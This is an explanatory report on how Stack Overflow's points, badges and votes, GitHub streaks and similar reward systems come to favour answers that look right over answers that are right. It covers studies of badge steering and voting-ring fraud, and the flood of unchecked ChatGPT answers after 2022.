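# How reputation and voting systems come to reward answers that look right over answers that are right

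## How do points, badges and accepted answers work?

A reputation system turns the reactions of a website's users to one another's posts into public scores. Question-and-answer sites and discussion forums use these scores to rank posts and to decide which contributors get some control over the site. Public leaderboards that rank AI models by readers' votes work in much the same way. These systems cost little because volunteers do the sorting, and they can cover millions of posts. Their weakness is that scores measure readers' approval, which follows correctness only when readers can check a post and do check it.

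Stack Overflow, a free question-and-answer site for programmers, is the main example in this report. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched it in 2008, and its rules spread to sister sites on other subjects, the Stack Exchange network. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) counted 130 communities in the network, all with the same incentives. Users post questions, answer other people's, and vote posts up or down. The score shown beside each post is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Each user also has a reputation, a running total of points earned mostly from other people's votes.

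### The points table

| What happens | Points to the post's author | Cost to the person who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone upvotes an answer | +10 | none |
| Someone upvotes a question | +10 | none |
| The asker accepts an answer | +15 | none |
| Someone downvotes an answer | −2 | 1 |
| Someone awards a bounty to an answer | +50 to +500 | the same amount |

The figures for answers have been stable for years. *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), a survey of people who answer questions on the site, lists 10 points for an upvote and 15 for acceptance. The downvote figures go back at least to Stack Overflow's *Important reputation rule changes* (2010). A bounty is reputation that a user gives up to attract answers to a neglected question. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) gives the range as 50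 to 500 points.

The value of an upvote on a question has changed twice. At launch it was the same as for an answer. In 2010 the company halved it to 5 points, hoping to steer people towards answering. Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) announced a return to 10 points, applied to every question upvote ever cast. The company expected about 2.4 million people to gain reputation that day. A user's total therefore depends on company policy as well as on what the user wrote.

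Points from votes also have a daily limit. Stack Overflow's *Reputation and voting*, the manual for the company's private-workspace product, sets it at 200 and exempts bounties and acceptances. Apache Answer's *Reputation*, the rulebook for a separate open-source program with a nearly identical points table, also has a limit of 200. Neither document governs the public Stack Overflow site, though its users generally cite the same number.

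Under the point values in the table, an author can gain points from an answer that voters reject. An answer with *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes has a score of *u* − *d*, but its author gains 10*u* − 2*d* points. For example, an answer with ten upvotes and thirty downvotes has a score of −20 but earns its author 40 points. The author breaks even only when downvotes outnumber upvotes five to one. Everyone who downvotes an answer also loses a point.

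### What reputation buys

A new account starts with 1 point and gains privileges at fixed point totals. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) describes rules under which users could upvote posts at 15 points and downvote them at 125. At 20,000 points, they became "trusted users", who could edit or delete other people's posts. Users don't need reputation to edit posts, but a newcomer's edit takes effect only after other users approve it.

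Stack Overflow's help text, quoted by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, says the highest-ranked users get "many of the same tools available to the site moderators" and that this is intentional. On most websites, only moderators can moderate. *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), an essay on a personal blog, points out that on Stack Overflow anyone with enough reputation can take part, though only moderators can issue warnings and suspensions. Stack Overflow depends on this arrangement for curation, the unpaid work of reading, voting, flagging, editing and deleting that keeps the site usable.

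So the people whose past posts voters liked get the most say over which posts survive, which is sensible if voters have good judgement. The same help text describes reputation as "earned by convincing your peers that you know what you're talking about". Convincing people and knowing the subject usually go together among programmers, but they are separate skills.

### Who judges what

Three kinds of recognition appear on the site, and each rests on a different judge.

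Only the person who asked the question can grant the acceptance mark, a green tick beside one answer. Askers did not know the answer, so they are often among the people least able to spot a subtle mistake in one. But they have the actual problem in front of them and can run the proposed code against it, which most passing readers cannot. An honest acceptance therefore means that the answer worked in one trial, on one machine, for someone who may not know what else to test. In guidance reproduced in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019), the site claims only that the accepted answer "worked for him or her personally". The site also warns that some askers never return to accept anything, and that those who do may leave the tick in place after a better answer arrives.

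Votes come from everybody else, and nothing in the procedure requires a voter to try an answer first. An upvote from someone who ran the code looks the same as one from someone who skimmed it and liked the layout. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a script picked new questions at random between June and October 2022 and gave each one or two anonymous upvotes. Because these votes were assigned by chance, they carried no information about quality, but they still counted towards reputation. The median asker in the sample had 15 points, so a single upvote raised that person's reputation by 67%.

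The random upvotes also made people more active. Of the 22,856 users in the final sample, those who received an upvote were 6.3% more likely than the rest to ask another question within four weeks, and 12.9% more likely to answer somebody else's. A second upvote had no further effect. The upvotes in this experiment went to questions, but Wachs and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Jiang (2025), who randomised upvotes on answers by already active users and found that they went on to answer 15% more. People respond to approval whether or not they earned it, so a site that gives approval carelessly will get more of whatever it approves.

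Badges, the third kind, are public awards for reaching a set target, usually a count. "Great Answer" goes to an answer with a score of 100. "Famous Question" is a gold badge for a question with 10,000 views, and a question about a common, badly explained error message could reach that number as easily as a well-written post. "Civic Duty" goes to users who cast 300 votes, regardless of how well they chose. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) notes that there are also badges for visiting the site every day over a long period.

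A few badges are tied more closely to content. "Populist" goes to whoever wrote an answer that scores more than twice as high as the accepted one, if the accepted one has a score above 10. It marks cases where voters preferred a different answer from the one the asker accepted, sometimes because the accepted answer had gone out of date. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 recipients that February. The company has also introduced badges for its coding challenges, which are separate from ordinary questions and answers. Some of these challenges are pass/fail, so an entry has to meet the challenge's own standard.

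### How a wrong answer can win both marks

In an invented but realistic case, a beginning Python programmer asks how to remove the duplicates from a list while keeping the remaining items in their original order. Within minutes someone replies with one line, `list(set(items))`. The asker tries it on the list 1, 2, 2, 3, gets back 1, 2, 3, and accepts the answer.

The answer is wrong because the order of a Python set is arbitrary. Small whole numbers like these happen to come out in sequence, but a list of names may come out shuffled, and in a different order the next time the program runs. The line is short and familiar, though, and it does remove duplicates. Over the following months, twenty readers vote it up without running it. Its author has earned 215 points, which under the old thresholds was enough to vote both up and down.

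Later another user posts `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which does keep the order in current versions of Python, and gets four upvotes. Three readers who have run into the fault downvote the first answer. Its score drops from 20 to 17, its author loses 6 points, and each downvoter loses 1 point. The wrong answer is still marked as accepted and still has the highest score on the page. The correct one would need more than 34 votes to earn a Populist badge.

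Nobody in this story cheated, and only the first author and the asker were careless enough that they could reasonably be blamed. Each of the twenty voters added a little confidence that they didn't have.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Votes are a proxy for correctness, and reputation is a less direct proxy for how likely a person's next answer is to be correct. Proxies can be good. Many readers reach a programming question because they have the same fault in their own code, and some of them try the answer in their code before they vote. The more of these voters a question attracts, the more reliable the scores on its answers are.

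Problems arise when rewards depend on the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, says that a measure tends to become less accurate once people aim at it. Someone who wants points on Stack Overflow can work out the right answer or write something that readers will take for the right answer, and either earns 10 points per upvote. If the second takes less time, reputation will drift over the years towards people who are good at it. Some users bypass readers by forming voting rings, groups of accounts that upvote one another's posts regardless of quality. The problem also arises without fraud, because an honest user who answers quickly and never tests anything receives the same encouragement as a careful one, and may never find out which of their answers failed.

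How far points drift from measuring correctness depends on what they are worth and how easily a person can produce convincing text. Points have become valuable well beyond the site.

### Why the score matters elsewhere

Votes feed the site's ranking and search algorithms, so a high score brings more readers, who may add more votes. Wachs and colleagues found that their random upvotes made a question more visible and more likely to receive an answer. They also cite Muchnik and colleagues (2013), who found in an experiment on a social news site that one artificial upvote raised the final rating by 25%, because later voters followed it. Outside the site, material from Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and similar platforms appears in the great majority of search-engine results, according to research by Vincent and colleagues (2019) cited in the same paper.

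Reputation also matters outside the site. Studies of why people contribute have repeatedly found that some do it to show their skills to employers, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that hiring agencies could use their work on reputation fraud to decide whom to consider. Researchers have also used reputation as an indicator of skill, as in the survey of answerers mentioned earlier, which chose its participants by reputation rank, from 963,731 points down to 6,999.

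Answers and votes also matter because posts are used to train language models. The Stack Exchange network contributed about 3.4 times as much text by weight as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used training collection. Stack Overflow now sells access to its archive for training, and in October 2026 a banner above its article *A look back before we look forward* (2026) advertised "decades of verified, technical knowledge". For most posts, the only checking on public record is the kind described above, a tick from the asker and a tally of votes. Some of those voters will have verified the answer in the strict sense, by trying it and reporting what happened, but a buyer can't tell from the tally how many did.

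### Who can vote now

For most of the site's life, newcomers could not vote until they reached a reputation threshold. They could click the arrows before then, but *If more users could vote, would they engage more?* (2023) explains that the site stored those clicks in a separate table as feedback and never counted them as votes. New users normally had to earn some approval before voting, but one accepted answer or two upvotes was enough. This was a weak test of competence, though it meant that each additional voting account took some effort to set up.

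In 2025 Stack Overflow opened voting to all users through "free votes", which people can cast before they have the 15 points needed for a normal upvote or the 125 needed for a normal downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025). The company says these votes are meant to teach newcomers how voting works and give them a reason to come back. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) argued more broadly that the old barriers had been a practical way to keep out spam and bad actors but now worked against an open and inclusive site. For the same reason, the company eased the limits on commenting and, in 2026, dropped the 20-point requirement for public chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026).

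The company described free votes as a new kind of vote, distinct from voting "normally", but did not say in either 2025 announcement whether they change a post's score or its author's reputation. If they change neither, they are close to the old feedback clicks with a new name. If they change the score, readers with no record on the site can now help decide which answer comes first, and so can anyone willing to register many accounts.

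## How did people game points and badges before text could be generated?

Much of the gaming on Stack Overflow broke no rules. Someone who had cast 280 votes could earn the Civic Duty badge in an evening by voting on twenty more posts after barely reading them. Researchers call it steering when a reward changes what people do on a site or how much they do it. Voting badges are a good place to look for steering because casting a vote earns no reputation, so points can't explain why people vote more as they get close to a badge.

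### The pull of a nearby badge

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, in *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), worked out how a badge ought to affect someone who wants it. In their model, a user takes one action after another, choosing each time between asking, answering, voting on questions, voting on answers and doing something away from the site. Every user has a preferred mix of these, a set of probabilities *p*, and can switch to a different mix *x* at a cost. The authors set the cost at the sum of the squared differences between the two mixes, so small changes are nearly free and large ones are expensive. A badge gives the user a fixed benefit at every step after they win it. There is also a small chance after each action that the user leaves for good, which makes distant badges worth less than near ones. At any moment, the value of the user's position is

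*U* = *B* + *θF* − *g*(*x*, *p*)

where *B* is the benefit from badges the user already holds, *θ* is the probability of staying for another step, *F* is the value the user can expect from wherever the next action leads, and *g* is the cost of departing from the preferred mix.

The user picks *x* to maximize *U*, and Anderson and colleagues solve the problem backwards from the badge. Someone who has just won it has nothing more to gain, so they return to *p*. Someone one vote short can get the whole reward with a single click, so it is worth changing their habits a lot to get it. Someone three hundred votes short may well leave the site before getting there, so they hardly change their habits. Effort should therefore rise as the badge gets closer and drop once the user has it.

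The researchers compared this with a complete log of activity on Stack Overflow from its launch to the end of 2010. They looked at Civic Duty and a harder badge, Electorate, which requires 600 votes on questions and a minimum share of the user's votes to be on questions. They lined up the winners' histories so that day 0 was the day each person won the badge, and kept only users who were active at least 60 days before and after. Daily voting rose well above its usual level before day 0 and fell back almost at once afterwards. Asking and answering hardly changed. In the days before users won Electorate, their votes on answers dipped, which suggests that they were shifting their votes to questions to earn the badge.

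A second test used vote counts instead of dates. For every combination of question votes and answer votes, it measured how often a user's next action was another question vote. That share rose as users approached 600 question votes and fell once they had passed it.

Neither test measured how carefully people voted. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark in the paper's conclusion that users' votes on questions were "significantly more positive" before they won Electorate than after. Users may have upvoted without much thought while rushing to earn the badge, or they may have become stricter with experience.

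Anderson and colleagues also used the model to advise site designers on where to set a badge's threshold. In one example, the best threshold was 75 for a user who would otherwise perform the action only 5 times. This threshold made the rewarded action the largest possible share of everything the user did, but the calculation didn't include how well the user did it.

### Who actually chases badges?

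Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues showed in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) that a badge can look more powerful than it is when users' activity is lined up by the day they won it. Suppose a user who doesn't care about badges casts 2 votes on nine days out of ten and 22 on the tenth, an average of 4 a day. The busy days account for 55% of the votes, so the 600th vote, which wins the Electorate badge, has a 55% chance of falling on one. On average this user will cast 13 votes on the day they win, over three times their usual number, although the badge had no effect on them. A chart of thousands of such users would have a spike at day 0, the day they won.

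Hoernle and colleagues proved more generally that if a user's daily counts are independent, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the expected count on the winning day approaches *μ* + *σ*²/*μ* as the threshold grows. In the example, that is 4 + 36/4 = 13.

To separate real steering from this phantom kind, they examined the question votes of 6,916 people who won the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, covering five weeks on either side of the win. They fitted three models to most of the data: one in which nobody responds to the badge, one in which everybody responds equally, and one in which the strength of the response varies from person to person. The third best described the users left out of the fitting. In that model, 41.8% of the winners showed little or no steering, 20.9% showed strong steering, and the rest fell in between. At their peak, the strongly steered users cast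 about 15 more question votes a day than they normally would. Afterwards they nearly stopped voting, a bigger drop than the return to normal that Anderson and colleagues had assumed.

The literature review in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) cites some critics who argue that badges can undermine intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. The collapse in voting after the badge fits that claim, but it could also have happened because these users never had much interest in voting.

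The phantom effect weakens the earlier study but does not overturn it. It explains a spike on the day a user wins the badge, and perhaps part of the rise just before. The second test by Anderson and colleagues did not group votes by day, so the effect should not have influenced its result. The later data do rule out the idea that a badge changes the behavior of nearly everyone who wins it. But the sample contained only winners, so it leaves out anyone who chased the badge for a while and gave up.

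Hoernle and colleagues then surveyed 70 users, recruited through an advertisement on the site and paid $10 each. About 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, and half said they wanted more reputation. Only 12.9% of those who voted said a badge was among their reasons for voting. People may be reluctant to admit such motives, so the true figures could be higher, but the survey suggests that reputation mattered to more people than badges did.

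Even a minority of badge-chasers could have a large effect on Stack Overflow's scores, because so few people do most of the voting. Electorate winners were 0.18% of voters and had cast 38.4% of votes. Together with those who had won only Civic Duty, they made up less than 1% of voters and had cast 71% of votes. Much of the scoring therefore came from a small group of enthusiasts rather than a broad sample of programmers, and a fifth of the most active ones had started voting much faster to win a badge.

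### What happened when GitHub removed a reward

Researchers can learn more when a site removes a reward without warning, because users can't adjust beforehand. GitHub, the largest site for collaborating on open-source software, used to show on each developer's profile how many days in a row they had contributed and their longest such streak. GitHub removed both counters on 19 May 2016. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers before and after that date.

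Long streaks became rarer after the change. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 went on past 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Days with the bare minimum of one contribution also became less common, falling from 36% to 32% of days in streaks of 60 days or more. Before the change, the figure had been above 40% towards the end of long streaks, when developers had most to lose. Weekend work fell only slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0% of contributions among developers with streaks of 20 days or more.

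Some of the pressure seems to have come from friends. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had managed a streak of at least eight days were connected to someone else who had done so. A year later, the share was 26.5%.

The single-contribution days are the most relevant finding because they look like work done to keep the counter going. Moldon and colleagues thought such contributions were unlikely to be very useful, but they did not measure their quality. Other changes on GitHub could also have affected the comparison between years. But GitHub kept a coloured calendar of each developer's activity, so part of the incentive remained and the study may understate the counters' effect.

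The closest evidence on quality comes from Stack Overflow's editing badges, one of which rewards people for revising more than 500 answers. In *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*, Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018) analysed 3.87 million revisions to find out whether such badges did any harm. According to a summary by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, people edited more often as they approached a badge, and reviewers rejected more of their edits when they made many in a short time. This suggests hasty work but doesn't prove it, because more edits will produce more rejections even if their quality stays the same.

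### Six ways to cheat

Deliberate cheating is harder to study because Stack Overflow doesn't publish what it knows, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues turned to the "meta" sites, where users discuss how Stack Overflow and its sister sites are run and complain about one another. In March 2018 they searched two of these sites for "voting ring", found 8,551 posts, and coded a random 1,697 of them by hand. Only 74 described a way of manipulating reputation, and they sorted these into six schemes.

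| Scheme | How it works | Whose score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends, or one person with several accounts, upvote one another's posts | Members' scores rise |
| Bounty gaming | A user gives a bounty to a friend's answer instead of the best one, or offers a bounty and has friends upvote the question | The user's or friend's score rises |
| Badge hunting | A group votes a question down and an answer to it up, to win a badge for good answers to bad questions | The answerer's score rises |
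| Edit gaming | A user makes trivial edits to other people's posts, at 2 points for each one accepted | The editor's score rises |
| Revenge voting | Someone downvotes a batch of another user's posts, often after a quarrel | The victim's score falls |
| Closing ring | A group flags another user's posts for closure | The target's score falls |

The points table favours the four schemes that raise a score, because an upvote adds far more than a downvote takes away. Revenge voting can still do more harm than the lost points suggest. One victim complained that a few downvotes had pushed their questions to zero, where they would no longer stand out in search results.

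Voting rings were easy to start, because members with new accounts could earn the right to upvote by accepting one another's answers. One complaint described dozens of accounts, apparently belonging to students at the same university, that posted poor questions and answered them with mostly plagiarised material. In another case, a moderator told a user that he had deleted their account for taking part in a ring that was "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". This is about the most direct evidence there is that cheats made wrong answers look right, and it is only one moderator's description of one ring.

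Users could game bounties to create points as well as transfer them. At the old rate of 5 points per question upvote, a user who offered a 50-point bounty got it all back after ten upvotes and gained points from every upvote after that. In one case, a user answered a bounty question and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a newcomer posted nearly the same answer with some names in the code changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. A well-established user reportedly placed bounties on three questions to lift a friend over the threshold for moderation privileges.

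The evidence for the last few schemes is thinner. The badge in the hunting scheme was Reversal, which required a question score of −5 and an answer score of 20. A ring would have needed at least twenty accounts to reach those scores by itself, and the quoted complaint is about ordinary readers piling votes onto answers to terrible questions. Stack Overflow's *Adios to unfriendly badges, ahoy Lifejacket and Lifeboat* (2019) announced the end of Reversal, but the company said it wanted to replace the badge with something more encouraging. Even the user quoted as saying that closing rings existed wasn't sure whether they were malicious.

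The 74 posts also can't be used to determine which scheme was the most common. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that voting rings were, but "voting ring" was their search term. The list of schemes isn't entirely settled either. The abstract of the study's 2024 journal version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing*, gives the number of types as four.

### Finding the cheats

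Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then tried to find cheats automatically. Stack Overflow doesn't reveal who voted for whom, so they looked for suspicious behaviour in public data.

Their first method looks for groups. It starts with every pair of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions, 21,072 people in all, and links them in a network. A standard clustering technique, the Louvain algorithm, then splits the network into groups whose members dealt with one another more than chance would predict. (For two users with *k*₁ and *k*₂ exchanges, in a network with *m* in total, chance predicts about *k*₁*k*₂/2*m* between them.) The authors kept only isolated groups, with no links to anyone outside, and applied one of three further tests:

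- The members had given one another many answers, all of them quickly.
- The members had given one another many answers and accepted every one.
- The members had posted questions, and in some versions answers, that were nearly identical.

The speed test worked best. It picked out 37 groups containing 111 people when it required at least eight answers inside the group, all given within 24 hours.

The second method looks for individuals whose reputation jumped between public releases of Stack Overflow's data about three months apart. The average active user gained around 15 points in that time. Of the three cut-offs tested, the lowest flagged 20,566 people, who had each gained roughly 440 points or more, and the highest flagged 1,858, who had gained nearly 2,000.

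To check the results, the authors looked up flagged users' reputation histories on the site. They counted a user as a probable cheat if the history contained "User was removed", which means Stack Overflow had deleted the account of someone who had voted for that user, or "voting corrected", which means it had cancelled a run of votes from one person. One user had lost 1,820 points in a day to such a correction. The share of flagged users with either entry averaged 58% across the six versions of the group method that the authors checked, and 73% for the speed test. For the second method, they checked samples of 84 to 91 people at each cut-off, and the average was 78%. They summarise these results as around 60–80%.

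But these entries record what happened to a voter's account or votes, and the person whose history they appear in may have done nothing wrong. According to Stack Overflow's help pages, which the paper reproduces, an account may have disappeared at its owner's request. A run of votes may have come from an admirer who read one good answer and then upvoted everything else by the same author. It may also have been revenge, in which case the user who received the votes was the victim. The 2024 version describes the result more neutrally, saying that flagged users "experienced reductions in their reputation scores".

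A further problem with the second method is that the more votes people receive, the more likely it is that at least one came from an account that later vanished. If that were true of one vote in 500, someone with 20 votes would have a 4% chance of an entry in their history, and someone with 1,000 votes would have an 86% chance, even if neither had cheated. A method that flags people for gaining a lot of reputation will therefore tend to pass this check even if it can't detect fraud. The results look consistent with this problem. Probable cheats found by the second method had an average reputation of 19,190, of which Stack Overflow had removed 147 points, less than 1%.

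A sudden jump in reputation isn't necessarily suspicious either. The highest cut-off is about 22 points a day, or a little over two upvotes on answers, which an honest enthusiast could manage. Someone might also happen to write one very popular answer. *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users expertise* found that 12% of users owed their entire reputation to one answer.

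The evidence for the group method is stronger. Its suspects had far less reputation, so chance entries should have been rarer. Thirty of the 37 groups found by the speed test included someone with a relevant entry, and in 80% of those thirty the points had disappeared while the group was still active, which also supports the method. In just over half of the 37, every member had lost points. The remaining suspects might be cheats whom Stack Overflow missed, as the study suggests, or colleagues who happened to answer each other's questions.

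Neither method can measure how common cheating was. Stack Overflow deletes the accounts and posts of the worst offenders, so they are missing from the data, and a ring that deliberately interacted with outsiders would not have formed an isolated group. The flagged users' answers were also not checked for correctness.

### What kept gaming in check

Bosu, Corley and colleagues wrote in *Building Reputation in StackOverflow* that a high reputation score "requires technical expertise and sustained effort". They also advised newcomers on how to earn one quickly, so they evidently thought tactics could help, but tactics only helped people who had something to post.

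Users who lacked the expertise could copy answers or find accomplices to vote for them, but both methods left traces. A suspicious reader could compare a copied answer with the original, as the user who lost the bounty did. Accomplices voted repeatedly for the same people, and Stack Overflow ran a daily automated check for this pattern. Users caught cheating often kept their accounts. One user in the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues still had an account after 78 separate entries for removed or corrected votes.

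The other option was to write new answers that were fluent but wrong. There was no original to compare them with and no odd voting pattern. But writing enough of them to build a reputation required knowing the vocabulary, the common libraries and what a solution normally looks like, and someone who knew all that could usually have written correct answers with about the same effort.

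## What changed when a plausible answer cost almost nothing?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Someone who knew nothing about programming could now get a fluent answer to almost any programming question in seconds and post it on Stack Overflow. The site's moderators banned such answers within a week, and the programmer Simon Willison (2022) quoted the main passage of their announcement on 6 December.

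In Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022), the moderators described one problem with three parts: ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, "they typically look like they might be good", and they were very easy to produce. Many people who posted them lacked both the knowledge and the patience to check them first. Users had already posted thousands, and recognizing a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. The moderators said this had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who curated the site.

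*SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces ChatGPT's answer to a question about how to undo recent commits, or saved sets of changes, in Git, a tool that programmers use to keep track of versions. ChatGPT recommended the command `git delete commit`, said it would remove the last commit without touching the user's files, and gave instructions in three numbered steps. Git has no such command. Anyone who tried it would get an error message at once, but someone who only read the answer would see tidy instructions and a plausible-sounding command.

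### Why it took all three

Stack Overflow could probably have coped with answers that were only wrong, only plausible, or only easy to produce. Readers could have downvoted obviously wrong answers at a glance, as they did with spam, and the site could have removed them quickly. Correct answers would have been welcome, however little effort they took to produce.

Stack Overflow had contained wrong but convincing answers for years, such as the one-line Python answer described earlier, but people wrote them by hand, which limited their number. ChatGPT removed that limit, and it was wrong often enough for this to matter. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) tested ChatGPT on the site's own questions and found that more than half of its answers were incorrect.

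A filter of this kind can handle only so many answers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) states that checking in scientific publishing is sustainable only while the effort to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can supply. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, 3,000 answers would take volunteers 500 hours. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), which is about open-source software, calls the underlying problem generation-verification asymmetry, meaning that the effort needed to produce a contribution falls faster than the effort needed to assess it.

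The moderators' first reason depends on the model, and they were judging the ChatGPT of 2022. A more accurate model does less harm per answer, but its remaining errors are harder to find. If each answer takes ten minutes to read, a reviewer finds an error every 20 minutes on average when half the answers are wrong. When one in twenty is wrong, finding an error takes 200 minutes, and the reviewer will probably be reading less carefully by the end.

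### What an hour of posting could earn

Points made the problem worse, because one upvote on an answer pays for five downvotes. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Careful answer | Generated answer, posted unread |
|---|---|---|
| Author's time per answer | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Answers per hour | 3 | 30 |
| Average points per answer | 12 | 1.8 |
| Points per hour | 36 | 54 |
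| Expert reading needed to check an hour's posts | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The average of 1.8 points is based on 20% of generated answers getting one upvote and 10% getting one downvote, or 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 2. The last row uses ten minutes of reading for any answer, whoever wrote it. Although 80% of generated answers get no upvote, someone posting them earns 50% more points an hour than someone writing careful answers. If only 14% of the generated answers got an upvote, they would still match the careful ones at 36 points an hour.

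The same arithmetic discourages people from checking what they post. Spending ten minutes checking each answer would cut an author's output from 30 answers an hour to five at most. To keep earning 54 points an hour, the author would need 10.8 points per answer, six times as many as before. Voters might reward the improvement, but only if they noticed it.

Deletion can remove the advantage. If moderators delete a third of the generated answers and the posters lose those points, the return falls from 54 to 36 points an hour, the same as for careful work. But reviewers have to find the wrong answers first. If half of the 30 answers are wrong and reviewers pick posts at random, they must read about 20 to find ten to delete. Making the two methods earn points at the same rate therefore takes three hours and twenty minutes of expert work for every hour of posting.

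An author's return also depends on which posts the moderators delete. According to the manual for Stack Internal, the company's private-workspace product, deleted posts in most cases affect neither the author's reputation nor the voters', so the author usually gets back the points lost to downvotes. If moderators delete only the three downvoted answers in the example, and none of these had an upvote, the author's return rises from 54 points to 60.

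The people posting in December 2022 may not have been after points. The moderators described many of them as simply trying out ChatGPT. But a reward of this kind would have remained after their curiosity wore off. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on the Python language's forum, one participant worried that people and bots would use generated answers to build trust on the site and then send spam.

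### Who does the checking?

The poster in the example left five hours of reading to other people. Economists call this an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) applies the term to open-source software, where developers submit changes to a project's code and volunteer maintainers review them. "Slop" is the developers' word for low-quality generated material.

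Much of the evidence comes from complaints. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) examined how developers discussed AI slop on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum. Reviewers felt that submitters were using them as unpaid prompt writers, and one described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The researchers chose discussions that used the phrase "AI slop", so the sample is full of people who were already annoyed. The discussions are good evidence of how the burden feels to reviewers, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

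Even accurate reports can burden reviewers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* discusses AI-assisted bug reports that identified real problems but ran to hundreds of repetitive lines, so reviewers had to search for the finding. Developers blamed contribution graphs, like the calendar on GitHub profiles, for favouring quantity, and bug bounties pay cash for reports. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), software projects are increasingly adopting rules meant to protect reviewers' attention.

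### What limits and penalties change

Stack Overflow already had rules that slowed down prolific posters, the best known being a limit of 200 points a day from votes. In the example, someone posting unread answers would reach the limit after about three hours and forty minutes, and the careful author after five and a half hours. It therefore doesn't affect someone who posts for an hour in the evening. Because the limit counts points rather than posts, by the time it took effect the first person would have posted 111 answers, which would take an expert more than 18 hours to read. The limit mainly helps by giving other people time to notice what an account is doing, since even one that earned the maximum every day would need 100 days to reach the 20,000 points of a "trusted user".

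Limiting posts is more direct. Henry Ecker, writing on the network's discussion site, quotes a statement that soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow made new users wait 30 minutes between their first posts instead of 3. The longer wait cuts the number of generated answers a newcomer could post in an hour from 20 to two, the points earned from 36 to 3.6, and the time needed to check the answers from more than three hours to 20 minutes. But the newcomer still earns as many points per minute of work, because they can do something else while waiting, such as post from a second account.

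Moderators responded mainly with suspensions. They wrote that they needed to deal with users rather than individual posts, and that they would impose sanctions on anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". This saves a lot of reading, because a moderator only has to establish that a person is posting generated text, not that each answer is wrong. One suspension also stops all of that person's posts for as long as it lasts.

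A suspension hurts an established user much more than someone with a three-day-old account, who has little to lose. Stack Exchange sites show a suspended user's reputation as 1 and restore the real total afterwards, so the user temporarily loses standing and privileges.

Readers now also ask whether a person or a program wrote an answer, and they sometimes get it wrong. One participant in the Python forum's discussion admitted wrongly accusing a Stack Overflow user of posting generated text. Another, who worked at OpenAI, had seen many examples of strange code that people blamed on ChatGPT and thought most of it came from elsewhere, since confused beginners have always written bizarre things.

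Deletion deters bad answers only for a limited time. Stack Overflow's *Reputation and Historical Archives* (2012) announced that users would keep the points from a deleted post if it had a score of at least 3 and had been visible for at least 60 days. The company wanted to be fair to people whose good answers had gone out of date. But the rule also lets someone keep the points from a generated answer that meets both conditions, even if an expert later shows that it is wrong. Most of the answers in the example would never score that highly, and those that did would be the most convincing ones.

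### Good writing as a sign of effort

Before 2022, readers who judged an answer by how it was written, and voted without running the code, were using a lazy but somewhat useful test. A clear, well-organised answer to the asker's particular problem took time to write, and someone who spent that time had often taken some care over the facts as well.

Economists explain this with the theory of signalling, which Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is informative if it is easier to send for people who have the quality that others are looking for. Suppose a well-written answer is worth ten minutes of its author's time. An expert who can write one in six minutes will do so, and a beginner who needs fifteen won't, so readers can infer expertise from the writing. If a tool lets both of them produce one in a minute, both will use it, and readers can no longer tell them apart by the writing. The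 writing may be better than before, which makes the change easy to miss.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) is the most detailed test of this argument. It uses data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Employers could not see who had used a language model, but the researchers could see who had used the writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023.

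To measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had evidently read the job description, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as good English. A proposal almost identical to another from the same worker got nothing for tailoring. The researchers also estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged only about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

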